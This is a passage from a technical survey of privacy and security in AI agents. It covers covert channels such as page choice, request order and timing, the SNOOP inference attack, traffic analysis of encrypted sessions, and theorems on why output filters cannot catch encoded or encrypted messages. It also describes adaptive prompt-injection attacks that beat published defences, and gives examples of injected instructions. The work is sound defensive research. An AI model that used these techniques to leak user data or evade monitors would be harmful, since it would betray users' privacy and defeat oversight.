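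|---|---|---|
| Whether a request arrives | 1 | 89.6% |
| Which of k pages the agent picks | log₂ k | 93.8% |
| How many requests arrive, with k possible counts | log₂ k | 73.5% |
| The order of m requests | log₂ m! | 67.9% |
| When a request arrives, in b time slots | log₂ b | 58.6% |
| How much data the agent fetches, in b size ranges | log₂ b | 62.4% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The percentages exclude trials in which the agent gave no signal, which mainly affected the last row. Agents usually fetch whole files, so the amount of data gave a signal in only 41.5% of trials.

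A hostile model can leak a lot of information through the order of its requests. It can open three pages in 3! = 6 orders, which is 2.6 bits. Thirteen pages have about 6.2 billion orders, more than the number of possible passport numbers, so the model could reveal the user's whole passport number by opening thirteen ordinary pages in a chosen order.

Errors reduce these capacities. If the four references are equally likely and wrong inferences are spread evenly, a signal with error rate e carries

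2 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) − e log₂ 3 bits.

The choice of page then carries about 1.6 of its 2 bits, and timing carries about 0.4. A timing signal took 26.5 seconds, compared with 6.4 for a choice of page. But the agents in this test were not trying to send anything. A hostile model could repeat each signal until the attacker received it reliably.

### Inferring a user's interests from an agent's choices

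Liang and colleagues built SNOOP, an attack that exploits the agent's choice of page. The attacker runs a website and gets a link to it onto a page that the agent visits during its normal work. The attacker doesn't know what the user asked and can't observe the agent's visits to other sites.

In one example, a user asks why influenza can be more deadly than COVID-19 among children. The agent follows a link to "additional references" and reaches the attacker's site:

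1. The site offers references on "Clinical Outcomes" and "Biological Mechanisms". The agent picks the second.
2. The next page offers "Immune Response" and "Pathogenesis". The agent picks the first.
3. The attacker infers that the agent is researching the biology of immune responses.

SNOOP narrows the topic in steps because agents choose less predictably from long lists. With 16 references instead of four, the attacker's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 50%, and to 13% when the topics overlapped. If the agent ignores a page of links, SNOOP repeats the page, returns to a broader topic or resumes an earlier line of inquiry. It keeps a record of the agent's choices between visits, and a language model then reconstructs the user's question from that record.

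The researchers tested four agents (Codex, OpenHands, IterResearch and Open Deep Research), each with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They used 500 questions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and 378 turns of dialogue based on 26 user profiles. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of the attacker's inferences that are right, with recall R, the share of the true facts that the attacker finds:

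F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

SNOOP scored 0.89 for the concepts in the StackExchange questions and 0.80 for facts in the user profiles. It needed about six choices per question. A near miss, such as "endocrine disease" for "type 2 diabetes", earned half credit. The scores cover only the 94% of StackExchange questions and 83% of dialogue turns in which the agent left a usable trail.

A control experiment gives good evidence that the information came from the agent's choices. When the researchers replaced Codex's choices with random ones, the F1 score on StackExchange fell from 0.81 to 0.10. (This test counted missing trails as zero.)

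Real attackers would probably get fewer agents to visit their site than Liang and colleagues did. The researchers ran the agents on a stored copy of part of the web and added their link to 2,600 pages that the agents had visited early in their searches in previous runs. An attacker would have to get links onto the right pages without knowing which pages the agents visit early.

SNOOP also recovers only information that affects an honest agent's research. A user's illness influences which medical pages the agent opens, but the digits of a passport number don't affect its browsing. Stealing the number this way would require a hostile model or an injected instruction.

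### Whether SNOOP breaks the Fides and GAAP guarantees

Liang and colleagues repeated the attack against four defences. Spotlighting marks web text as data, Firewalls filters what goes into and out of tools, Task Shield blocks actions that don't serve the user's task, and Fides, by Costa and colleagues, tracks labels. None lowered the F1 score by more than 0.03. With Fides, SNOOP still scored 0.87 on the StackExchange questions.

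The failure of the first three is unsurprising, because a request for a relevant reference serves the user's task and contains no private text to filter out. Huang and colleagues likewise found that counting only exact copies of private data can underestimate what an attacker learns.

Much of what SNOOP recovered would lie outside the guarantees of both Fides and GAAP as their designers state them. Fides labels the user's messages "public" by default, and GAAP's guarantee excludes anything in the prompt. In the StackExchange test, the secret was the user's question. In the dialogue test, the attacker pieced together profile facts from several requests, such as one in which the user wanted to stay in the Netherlands to study. Users may still consider this information private, and the default settings don't protect it.

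However, Liang and colleagues departed from Fides's default. They labelled the user's questions and private context "confidential" and web content "untrusted", and checked outgoing tool calls against these labels. Under Costa and colleagues' published rule, a tool call inherits the label of the conversation that produced it, so a confidential question would make every later search and page request confidential. A policy that kept confidential data from public websites would have refused all of them.

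SNOOP still got a usable trail from 92% of the StackExchange questions with Fides in place, so the policy must have allowed most requests. Liang and colleagues don't explain why or report how many calls Fides blocked. Their check may have searched each request for confidential values but ignored the conversation's label, or it may have exempted browsing.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a label check loose enough to allow open web research doesn't stop this leak. It doesn't show that a strict check would fail, though a strict check would prevent the research.

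Liang and colleagues did not test GAAP. Under its published rules, GAAP would protect a medical file better than text typed into the prompt. If a quarantined model reads the file and picks a link, the link carries the file's label. Before requesting the page, GAAP asks the user whether the website may have the medical file. If the user had typed "I have diabetes" into the prompt, GAAP could let the choice of link through without asking.

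### Fetching more pages than the agent needs

Liang and colleagues propose a cure called Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval (SOR). It separates the pages that the runtime requests from the pages that the agent reads:

1. When the agent opens a page, the runtime fetches everything the page links to, whatever the user asked, and stores it locally.
2. The agent chooses among the stored copies, so the website can't observe its choice.
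3. If the agent needs something that isn't stored, the runtime requests it in a batch with randomly selected pages, in random order.

SOR lowered SNOOP's F1 score from 0.89 to 0.39 on the StackExchange questions and from 0.80 to 0.39 on the profiles. With SOR, the runtime fetched 4.3 to 4.5 times as many pages, and the models processed 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tokens and took about 1.3 times as long.

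The attacker still learns more than the F1 scores suggest. On StackExchange, recall barely changed, from 0.92 to 0.91, while precision fell from 0.87 to 0.29. The attacker's list still included nearly all the right concepts, but about seven in ten entries were wrong. Over many visits, an attacker might identify a user's real interests because they recur while the random ones change. Liang and colleagues report no test against an attacker who adapts to SOR in this way.

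The first and third steps give different kinds of protection. If a page has four links and the runtime always fetches all four, the agent's choice among them reveals nothing. In the third step, the batch has to include the page that the agent needs. Suppose the agent might want any of N equally likely pages and the runtime requests n of them, including the right one. An observer who sees the whole batch learns

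log₂(N / n) bits.

With 1,024 possible pages and a batch of four, the observer learns 8 bits instead of 10. Doubling the batch hides only one more bit.

Fetching every link also takes far more requests when the attacker uses several levels of pages. With four links on each page and four levels, the runtime would have to request 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 pages to hide a path of four pages. SOR has a fixed limit on page fetches, so it can't hide every choice on a site like this.

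### Delays inside a plan

A plan can leak a secret through its timing even if it always makes the same calls in the same order. Consider this plan in GAAP:

1. Search a travel site for "weather in Rome".
2. Look up "passport number".
3. If it is above 500 million, go to line 4. Otherwise, go to line 5.
4. Read a very large file from the user's disk, then go to line 5.
5. Search the travel site for "weather in Paris".

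Both paths reach line 5, so GAAP doesn't give the search on that line the passport's label. The site receives the same two searches whatever the passport number is, but a longer gap between them reveals that the number is above 500 million.

Stanley and colleagues claim that GAAP resists leaks through calls made or withheld, but their claim does not cover delays. The leak above follows from their published rules, though nobody appears to have tested it on the software. Costa and colleagues explicitly exclude timing and the length of network messages from their definition of secrecy. LLMbda's theorem has a similar limit because it compares only what programs produce, not how long they take.

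As with endless loops, GAAP could close this leak by keeping the passport's label on every later call. It could instead make both branches take equally long, which would slow down the faster one.

### Reading the topic of an encrypted session

An outsider can also learn something from the connection between the user and the model. TLS, the encryption that protects most web traffic, hides the contents of a message but reveals its length:

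encrypted length = original length + a constant.

Many AI services send each token as soon as the model produces it. Someone who runs the user's Wi-Fi or internet connection can therefore record the length of each transmission and the pauses between them. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether these reveal the topic of a conversation.

Researchers sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions and trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering traffic. To test whether the classifiers had learned the topic rather than particular versions of the question, they held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

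The main measure averages a classifier's precision over different levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 50% and a perfect classifier 100%. The best classifier for each model scored between 71.2% and 100.0%, and most scored above 90%.

The researchers then projected the results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, they estimated that an eavesdropper could catch a fifth of the money-laundering conversations without any false alarms.

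The test set is too small to confirm this estimate. Even if a classifier had raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1 in 3,900, at 95% confidence. At that rate, there would be about 2.6 false alarms for every 10,000 unrelated conversations, compared with 0.2 correct alarms, so only about 7% of alarms would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about the projection. However, an eavesdropper who watches one person repeatedly could combine evidence from several conversations.

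Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* highlights a study of speculative decoding, in which software guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. The number of correct guesses affects the traffic, so an eavesdropper could identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent. Accuracy was over 75% at a low randomness setting and ranged from 24% to 99.6% at a higher one, depending on the type of speculative decoding.

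Another customer of the same service can also exploit timing. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work on services that reuse stored computations for similar prompts. The customer submits a guessed prompt and measures the response time. A fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent a similar prompt.

Agents produce further patterns because they also contact tools and websites. AgentPrint analyses encrypted traffic between users and cloud-based agents. When Liang and colleagues adapted it to their own tests, it identified the broad category of 43% of the StackExchange tasks but only 16% of the dialogue tasks. It recovers far less detail than SNOOP, but the attacker doesn't need to run a website that the agent visits.

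### Padding and fixed schedules

McDonald and Bar Or tested three ways of disguising model traffic:

| Method | Classifier score before | Classifier score after |
|---|---|---|
| Add text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Insert fake messages at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The first row is for GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service, and the other rows are for the same model on OpenAI's. Grouping tokens worked considerably better on most of the other models tested. Fake messages doubled or tripled traffic.

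OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI had introduced protections by November 2025, according to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the same research. Microsoft claims that random padding on Azure reduced the attack enough that it is no longer a practical risk. The paper's score of 92.9% doesn't show whether this is true, because unprotected models with scores of about 90% to 93% had projected precision ranging from about 1% to 100% for the easiest 5% of target conversations. Azure's padding may therefore be enough against this classifier, but it doesn't guarantee protection against a better one.

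Padding every message to the same length and sending messages at a fixed rate gives much stronger protection. If the service also keeps sending dummy messages after the answer ends, the traffic looks the same whatever the model writes. These measures make the user wait longer and the service send more data. McDonald and Bar Or also mention NetShaper, which adjusts message sizes and timing at regular intervals. It sets a mathematical limit on what an eavesdropper can learn, and its operator can loosen that limit to reduce the extra traffic.

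Running the model on the user's own computer removes this connection. Confidential computing leaves it observable, and an eavesdropper needs only the lengths and timing of encrypted messages on their way to the server. A virtual private network (VPN) can hide the pattern from the owner of a café's Wi-Fi if it mixes the session with other traffic, but the VPN's operator can still observe the connection to the model.

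### Monitoring covert channels at the exit

In May 2026, Metere proposed a monitor that checks outgoing messages for covert channels just before they leave. The proposal assumes that an attacker already controls what the agent tries to send and when, but not the monitor. Each text message passes through up to ten stages. Some remove hidden characters or rewrite the text to destroy information encoded in it. Others delay messages or limit how many the agent can send.

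The monitor also gives each destination a budget of covert bits, which refills over time. It estimates how much hidden data a message could contain and subtracts that from the budget. For example, a suspicious base64 string of n characters counts as up to 6n bits. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages.

Like a bit budget that resets every month, this budget limits the speed of a leak but not its total size. An attacker with several addresses can also use several budgets at once.

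Metere tested the monitor with fifteen programs that hide data in text, images and audio. The monitor reduced the recoverable information to zero on every channel except the average brightness of images, where it only limited the leak. The results are encouraging, but Metere designed both the attacks and the defence, and the results don't rule out other hiding methods that the monitor fails to recognise.

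SNOOP uses the choice among ordinary web pages as a channel. Metere's list includes the timing and size of messages but not this choice. An agent's request for a page about immune responses contains no hidden characters or suspicious strings, so it would probably not count against the budget. The monitor also works on outgoing messages, and a page request may not pass through it.

In one stage, the monitor has a language model rephrase each message to remove information hidden in the choice of words. Unless that model runs locally, its provider also receives the message. If the model is unavailable, the monitor skips this stage and continues, so an attacker who can overload the model can avoid the rewriting.

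Metere offers random delays and a fixed schedule as defences against timing leaks. Random delays add little overhead but only reduce the leak, because an attacker can repeat a signal and average out the noise. Metere acknowledges that only sending at a constant rate closes the timing channel completely, and that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. A runtime with labels can block that message if its labels show that the choice depended on private data. An exit monitor that checks only the message can't do this.

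### The price of closing each channel

The runtime can close a channel by making the agent's visible behaviour the same whatever the private data contains. The table gives one way to do this for each of the six observations.

| What the outsider observes | How to close the channel | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a request arrives | Block requests that depend on private data | Some harmless requests fail |
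| Which page the agent picks | Fetch every page it could pick | Many more requests |
| How many requests arrive | Always send the same number | Unnecessary requests |
| Their order | Use a fixed order, such as alphabetical | Little, if no request needs another's result |
| When they arrive | Send on a fixed schedule and fill gaps with dummy requests | Delays and extra traffic |
| How much data the agent fetches | Always fetch whole files, padded to a fixed size against eavesdroppers | Extra traffic |

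These measures work only together. The model can still leak data despite a fixed order if it can choose which pages to request, and despite a fixed schedule if it can choose how many slots to leave empty.

Dummy requests can hide an agent's activity from an eavesdropper who sees only encrypted traffic, and extra page requests can hide its interests from a website. But the runtime can't send an airline dummy check-ins, because the airline would act on them.

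The overhead therefore depends on the agent's task. A flight check-in usually needs the same few calls to the same airline, so a runtime can fix their number and order with little overhead. A research agent chooses pages according to what the user wants to know. On the open web, decoys can make those choices harder to interpret but can't hide them completely without unreasonable overhead. For a sensitive topic, the agent could instead search a collection the user downloaded in advance, such as a complete copy of an encyclopaedia. No website could then observe which articles the agent reads, but the agent couldn't find anything newer than the copy.

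## How filters, judge models and training compare

A label check allows or blocks outgoing data based on where the data came from. Heuristic defences rely on what a message contains or seems to mean. They need no labels and work on any text, but they only lower the chance of a leak.

### How each defence works

An output filter checks text before it leaves the system. The simplest kind is a data-loss rule, which blocks any message that matches a pattern, such as nine digits in a row. This rule is deterministic and guarantees that no message with nine consecutive digits leaves through the channel it guards, but a passport number can still leak because the model can write the digits as words. Other output filters use a language model to judge what the text reveals. They recognise more wordings but make mistakes.

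An input classifier examines text before the agent reads it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested several. Most were small language models fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. Developers can promise at most a catch rate on attacks similar to the ones used in training.

A judge model checks each tool call the agent proposes and returns "allow" or "deny". It can take the user's request into account, which a pattern-matching filter can't. But the judge that Stanley and colleagues compared with GAAP also read the untrusted text in the conversation, so an injection could mislead both the judge and the agent.

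Training changes the agent's own model. Developers train it on examples of injected text and reward it for continuing with the user's task. The protection depends on how well the model generalises to attacks that were not among those examples.

### Why an output filter cannot recognise every encoding

Suppose a filter knows that the user's passport number is 123456789 and blocks every version of it that the designers thought of. A hostile model can replace each digit with a different one, using a code that the attacker knows. Depending on the code, the passport number can become any number with nine different digits. There are

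10 × 9 × 8 × … × 2 = 3,628,800

such numbers. To block all these codes, the filter would have to block every one of those numbers, including harmless order numbers. If the code can also change from one position to the next, any nine-digit number might be the passport number.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, turn this into a theorem about filters that judge the meaning of a message. They assume that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its output, and that the filter doesn't know which transformations the recipient can undo. They also require the filter to be consistent. If it forbids a message, it must forbid any encoded version that the recipient can decode. The proof is short:

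1. Suppose the filter allows a message x and forbids a message y.
2. Some reversible transformation g turns y into x.
3. The recipient may know how to reverse g and so recover y from x.
4. The filter must therefore forbid x, which contradicts step 1.

A filter that meets these conditions has to allow everything or forbid everything.

This is a worst-case result because it allows for recipients who might know any code. A real attacker has to get the code to the model, and the model has to apply it correctly. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that language models often make arithmetic mistakes, but point out that a model that can run programs can avoid them. If the code arrives in an injected email, a filter that also reads the email might notice it. A model sabotaged during training could already know the code.

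The same paper gives a second limit, which applies when agents write programs. By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given property. A filter therefore can't always determine whether a script would send the passport number to a stranger. Strictly, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but people who write malware detectors face much the same difficulty on real ones.

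Label checks escape both limits because they ignore the wording, at the price of also blocking harmless messages that carry the passport's label.

### Harmless pieces that add up

A filter that checks each message separately can also miss a secret that the model sends in parts. Glukhov and colleagues call the general method a "mosaic prompt". In their example, a user asks for the functions of a ransomware program one at a time, each harmless on its own, and then puts them together. An agent could similarly reveal the passport number by making nine restaurant bookings and using one digit as the number of guests in each.

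Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much information a filtered model leaks this way. They used multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry that a safety filter had flagged. A small attacking model split each question into innocent-looking ones, put those to a larger model, and combined the answers. The filter checked all of the larger model's inputs and outputs.

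The researchers compared the attacker's confidence in the right answer before and after the attack. If the probability it gave that answer rose from p₀ to p₁, the leak was

p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

With logarithms to base 2, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 counts as about 2.9 bits. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but counts as only 0.03 bits, because the attacker still doesn't know the answer.

With Mistral 7B as the attacker, splitting the biology questions leaked 0.95 on this measure, compared with 0.43 for PAIR, a method meant to trick the larger model into answering directly. Splitting also set off the filter less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15 for PAIR. On chemistry questions, the difference in leakage was small enough to be due to chance. With Llama 8B, splitting leaked significantly more on both subjects. These secrets were facts from the larger model itself, not a user's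 private data, but an agent's filter has the same weakness if it checks only one message at a time.

A filter could instead keep a running total of what it has let through. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence that limits the total leak also makes the model less useful to honest users. Their scheme sometimes returns an empty answer, with a probability that depends on how much the answer could leak in the worst case. It can't distinguish honest users from attackers, so honest users get empty answers too.

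### Messages that no efficient filter can detect

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to show that an attacker can hide messages that no practical filter can detect. Ordinary generated text involves random choices of wording. The attacker replaces that randomness with an encrypted instruction, which also looks random, so the resulting text is almost exactly as likely to occur as innocent text. The model recovers the encrypted instruction from the wording, decrypts it and obeys.

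To get past an input filter, the attacker can lock the instruction with a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a long time even with many computers working in parallel. The version in the paper is

r^(2ᵗ) mod n, where n = p × q

and p and q are large secret primes. Anyone who doesn't know p and q has to square a number t times in a row. The attacker chose the primes and can take a shortcut:

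1. Compute e = 2ᵗ mod (p − 1)(q − 1).
2. Compute rᵉ mod n, which gives the same answer in far fewer steps.

The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but a filter that must run much faster than the model does not, so the filter can't distinguish the attack from innocent text.

If the model has a secret key, even a slower filter fails, because the attacker can encrypt the instruction with the same key or a matching public key. These versions of the theorem rely on standard assumptions about encryption.

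Ball and colleagues prove that for any model, there is another model whose harmful outputs no efficient output filter can distinguish from the original model's outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The paper is about harmful content, but a sabotaged model could use the same technique to encrypt the passport number for an attacker and hide it in an ordinary message.

A filter might rewrite messages instead of only blocking them. Ball and colleagues connect this kind of filter to watermarks, which are hidden marks that show which model wrote a text. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, an attacker can build instructions that survive the same editing.

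These theorems show that such models can exist, but Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the ones they construct are contrived. TrojanStego describes real models trained to hide short secrets in readable text. The best one sent the exact secret in up to 87% of tests, though rewording the text can destroy the hidden message. The theorems rule out a filter that works for every possible model, but a filter may still catch most leaks from models not trained to hide them.

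Ball and colleagues conclude that no filter outside a model can make it safe. A runtime with labels is also outside the model, but their theorems don't rule out its guarantee. The theorems concern filters that must accept nearly all innocent text, and a runtime may refuse innocent text whose label is too strict.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues tested defences against attackers who can revise their attacks. Their automated attacks repeatedly generate text, run it against the defended system, score the result, and use the scores to improve the next attempt. One version trains a language model to write the attacks, and another keeps the best attempts and has a model vary them. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

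Two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop users from getting harmful content out of a model. Attacks on them succeeded in 98% and 100% of cases. The table covers the other ten, which are meant to stop prompt injection.

| Defence | Method | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Separates trusted from untrusted text with markers | Above 95% |
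| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the data distracts a model from a test task | 100% |
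| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

These defenses had looked much stronger against fixed attacks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the standard attacks in AgentDojo, and the reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2%.

The successful attacks often looked like routine office text. One that got past Protect AI's classifier claimed that under a new company policy, the agent had to delete a tracking file whenever it rescheduled a meeting. A classifier strict enough to block this message would also block real notes about company policy.

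MELON looks for the effect of an injection instead of its wording. It runs the agent once on the user's request, then again with a harmless request to summarise the same data. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an instruction in the data. The attackers defeated this by adding a note that told any system summarising the file to ignore the instructions, so the agent made the malicious call only in the first run.

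The percentages describe determined attackers with plenty of computing power, so the chance that one unrevised email succeeds is probably much lower. The automated attack could also see how confident the classifiers were, which a real attacker may not be able to do. However, in the scenarios that both attempted, the human participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

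Five of the paper's fourteen authors also worked on CaMeL, so they have an interest in showing that its rivals fail. But others among the fourteen had helped develop Prompt Sandwiching and StruQ, and the paper reports that both failed too.

Kolluri and colleagues at Microsoft later cited these results to argue that heuristic defences don't provide strong guarantees. They concluded that relying on such defences alone "is not an option" in security-critical applications.

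### GAAP's seven attacks

Stanley and colleagues used seven attacks on 20 tasks to test an agent with no added protection, a judge model, GAAP and Conseca, which has a model write policies for each task. All four used GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Where the attacker's text appears | What it tells the agent to do |
|---|---|
| A file, as a fake error message | Email a list of the user's files to an outsider |
| A file, as fake messages from the user | Email a private plan to an outsider |
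| A file, as fake messages from the user | Make a different tool call depending on whether the user has diabetes |
| A list of discount coupons | Email the user's username to an outsider |
| An earlier message in the conversation | Begin every email with the user's social security number |
| An earlier message in the conversation | Add the user's phone number to every tool call |
| An earlier message in the conversation | Use the social security number wherever a task needs the phone number |

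All seven attacks succeeded on at least some tasks against the unprotected agent. Five succeeded on some tasks against the judge model, and five against Conseca. None succeeded against GAAP.

The judge and Conseca did particularly poorly on the diabetes attack and the swapped social security number, where the tool calls look like part of the task. For example, a social security number in a phone number field looks like any other string of digits. GAAP's interpreter had labelled the value "SSN" when looking it up, so it could check whether the recipient was allowed to have it. Stanley and colleagues note that a developer could tune the judge's instructions, but they expect this only to trade privacy against usefulness.

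The test has several limits. The researchers built the suite themselves to fit GAAP's threat model. Three of the attacks appear in the conversation, which Fides and CaMeL assume is trustworthy. The researchers also left CaMeL out of the privacy test.

The test is also small. The researchers expected 64 of the 140 combinations of task and attack to be vulnerable. Even if these were independent trials, zero successful attacks in 64 would show with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 4.6%. The claim that GAAP blocks every attack therefore rests on its design.

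### Extracting data without an injection

An outsider can also get private data by asking for it in a misleading way. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, published in September 2026, assumes an honest agent and an outsider who can only send it ordinary requests. In the paper's main example, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and Mark's ex-wife, Emily, wants to find it out. The paper describes three attacks:

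- **Shared page.** Emily creates a document for notes on Mark's care, fills in her own part, and asks the agent to complete Jane's.
- **Clean-up.** Emily lists true and false statements about Mark's health and asks the agent to delete the errors. The agent writes nothing private, but the statements it leaves are the true ones.
- **Two channels.** Emily emails the agent and tells it to reply only "completed". A separate shared page tells it to write down the details of Mark's case.

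The researchers ran these attacks on 105 scenarios, three times each, mainly with DeepSeek-V3.2. The table gives the share of private items that leaked.

| Defence | Shared page | Clean-up | Two channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that requires consent | 31.8% | 54.7% | 13.3% |
| Prompt with a strict consent procedure | 52.2% | 75.6% | 43.8% |
| Prompt about privacy norms | 89.9% | 67.7% | 43.8% |
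| Model that filters outgoing messages | 62.2% | 54.2% | 63.9% |
| FlowSeal | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.2% |

The strict procedure came from an automated search that improved the prompt against earlier attacks. It kept leaks from those attacks to 3% or less, but it did worse than the simpler consent prompt against the new attacks. The procedure begins when someone requests information, and the agent didn't recognise the shared page as a request, so it never reached the later steps.

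FlowSeal, the paper's own defence, uses ordinary code to intercept every outgoing call and track which private records the agent has read. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, a separate model compares the message with those records and returns "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". The agent can't skip this check, however it interprets the request.

The paper proves that FlowSeal leaks nothing unless the checking model wrongly answers "SAFE", so the guarantee depends on that model's accuracy. In a further test with the shared-page attack, the researchers replaced the model's answer with a constant "SAFE", and the leak rate rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. With a constant "BLOCKED", the leak rate was 1.3%, but the agent completed none of its legitimate tasks, compared with 72.4% normally. A system that blocks every message to an unapproved recipient should leak nothing to them, so the 1.3% suggests that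 either some data bypassed the check or the model that graded the results made mistakes.

The researchers also tried the clean-up attack on real Gmail and Notion accounts. FlowSeal let none of the private items through, while PrivacyChecker, a judge model that advises the agent but can't block a call, let through 34.7%. PrivacyChecker judged the page to be a way to coordinate Mark's treatment, as the attacker had described it.

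In Fides's published design, ordinary code checks the labels. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* contradicts this by claiming that Fides would be vulnerable to these attacks because a language model enforces its policies. The paper didn't test Fides. If Mark's records had the right labels and the policy checked who can read the shared page, Fides should block all three attacks. Even the request to delete a false statement would carry the label of Mark's records.

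### The best case for heuristics

Heuristics need much less preparation. A developer can add a classifier to an existing agent without labelling data, annotating tools or changing how the agent plans. The classifier can also examine the output of a shell command, which GAAP's annotations can't describe in advance. Detectors are easy to deploy and stop unsophisticated attacks, so Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, still call them a "useful—but limited" part of a defence.

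Heuristic defences also restrict the agent's work less. Kolluri and colleagues report that deterministic defences can reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, and that they compare poorly with heuristics when judged on task completion alone.

A model can distinguish between pieces of content that carry the same label. After Jane's agent reads Mark's records, everything it writes carries their label, including general advice about supporting a co-parent. FlowSeal's checking model can let the advice through and block the diagnosis. A judge model could also detect that an airline's marketing survey doesn't need the user's passport number, even though the user allows the airline to have it.

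Heuristics are better suited to catching mistakes than attacks. An agent that accidentally includes Priya's sales figures in an email to Marco isn't trying to get past a filter, so a filter that catches 95% of such mistakes in realistic tests will probably catch about the same share in use.

Models are also getting better at resisting injections. According to *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has six times fewer prompt-injection failures than a production model from four months earlier. The paper gives this as one reason for leaving prompt injection out of its threat model.

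A sixfold improvement greatly helps a user who receives a few malicious emails, but it helps less when an attacker targets the user persistently. Suppose the improvement cuts each email's chance of working from 5% to 0.83%, and that the attempts are independent.

| Malicious emails | Chance of at least one success before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 64% | 15% |
| 100 | 99% | 57% |

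An attacker who learns from failures would do better than this. The unprotected agent in Stanley and colleagues' tests also used GPT-5.6 Sol, and each of the seven attacks succeeded against it on some tasks. Three of the attacks came from the conversation, where a model has good reason to follow instructions, but the other four came from files and a list of coupons.

### When to combine a filter with labels

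A filter and a label check work well together if the filter can only refuse. The runtime first checks whether the user's policy allows the airline to have the passport number. A judge model then decides whether this request seems to need it. If the judge is wrong, the agent may fail to check the user in, but the number still can't go to anyone the policy excludes.

If a model's approval can override a label, as in FlowSeal, the agent can complete more tasks, but the guarantee no longer covers the messages the model approves. This tradeoff may be reasonable for general advice but not for passwords.

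An input classifier can make a labelled system easier to use. When it catches an injection, it prevents a hijacked task and a series of permission requests that a tired user might approve without reading.

A data-loss rule can catch some leaks that wrong labels would allow. For example, it can catch an exact copy of a passport number that the user typed into the request, which Fides's default labels and GAAP's guarantee leave unprotected. When the labels are right and the policy forbids the transfer, the rule adds nothing, because the runtime has already blocked the message.

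Adding more filters helps less than you would expect from multiplying their miss rates. Two filters that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss only 0.25% if their mistakes were independent, but an attacker can keep revising a message until it passes both. Nasr and colleagues' attacks still succeeded against several defences combined.

A filter can also disclose private data itself. FlowSeal's checking model receives the full text of every private record the agent has read. If that model runs on another company's servers, that company receives the records too. A user who doesn't trust the model provider would have to run the filter locally or approve the provider as a recipient.

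A filter offers little protection against a hostile model that is already allowed to send private data to a public place. For example, if the user has let a travel forum receive the booking email, the labels allow the model to post there, and a filter is unlikely to find a booking reference hidden in the post's wording. A fixed template would prevent the model from hiding data this way.

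## Testing a finished system and counting its cost

If a vendor claims that its agent never sends a passport number to anyone the user hasn't approved, an auditor can test the claim by running the agent twice with different passport numbers and comparing what it sends to unapproved recipients. This applies the definition of noninterference to the finished software, including any parts that a proof left out.

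### The paired-run test

A test of the flight assistant could work as follows:

1. Store the passport number 123456789. Fix everything else that could affect the run, including the user's request, the permissions, the files, the clock and the records of earlier tasks.
2. Run the agent and record everything each outside party can observe, such as tool calls, web requests, images that the answer loads, and prompts to the model's provider.
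3. Restore the starting state, change the passport number to 987654321, and run the agent again.
4. For each party that may not have the number, compare the two records.

If nothing else changed, any difference in step 4 is a leak. The travel site's records should be identical, but the airline's should differ because the user allows the airline to have the number.

The auditor also has to control the model's replies, because they can vary between runs. This is easy with Garby and colleagues' interpreter for LLMbda, where the auditor can replace the function that supplies the replies with a script. If the vendor claims that the guarantee holds for any model, the script should supply replies that a hostile model could give, including plans that leak data, such as one that searches for Rome or Paris depending on the passport number.

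Replaying the first run's replies in the second run can hide a leak. Suppose a quarantined model reads the passport scan and returns "123456789", which the agent emails to a stranger. If the auditor replays that reply, the stranger gets the same email in both runs, even if the passport number in the scan has changed, and the records match. The script should work out each reply from the prompt it receives, for example by copying the number from the scan. Simulated websites should also base their replies on what the agent sends, since a real airline's reply may depend on it.

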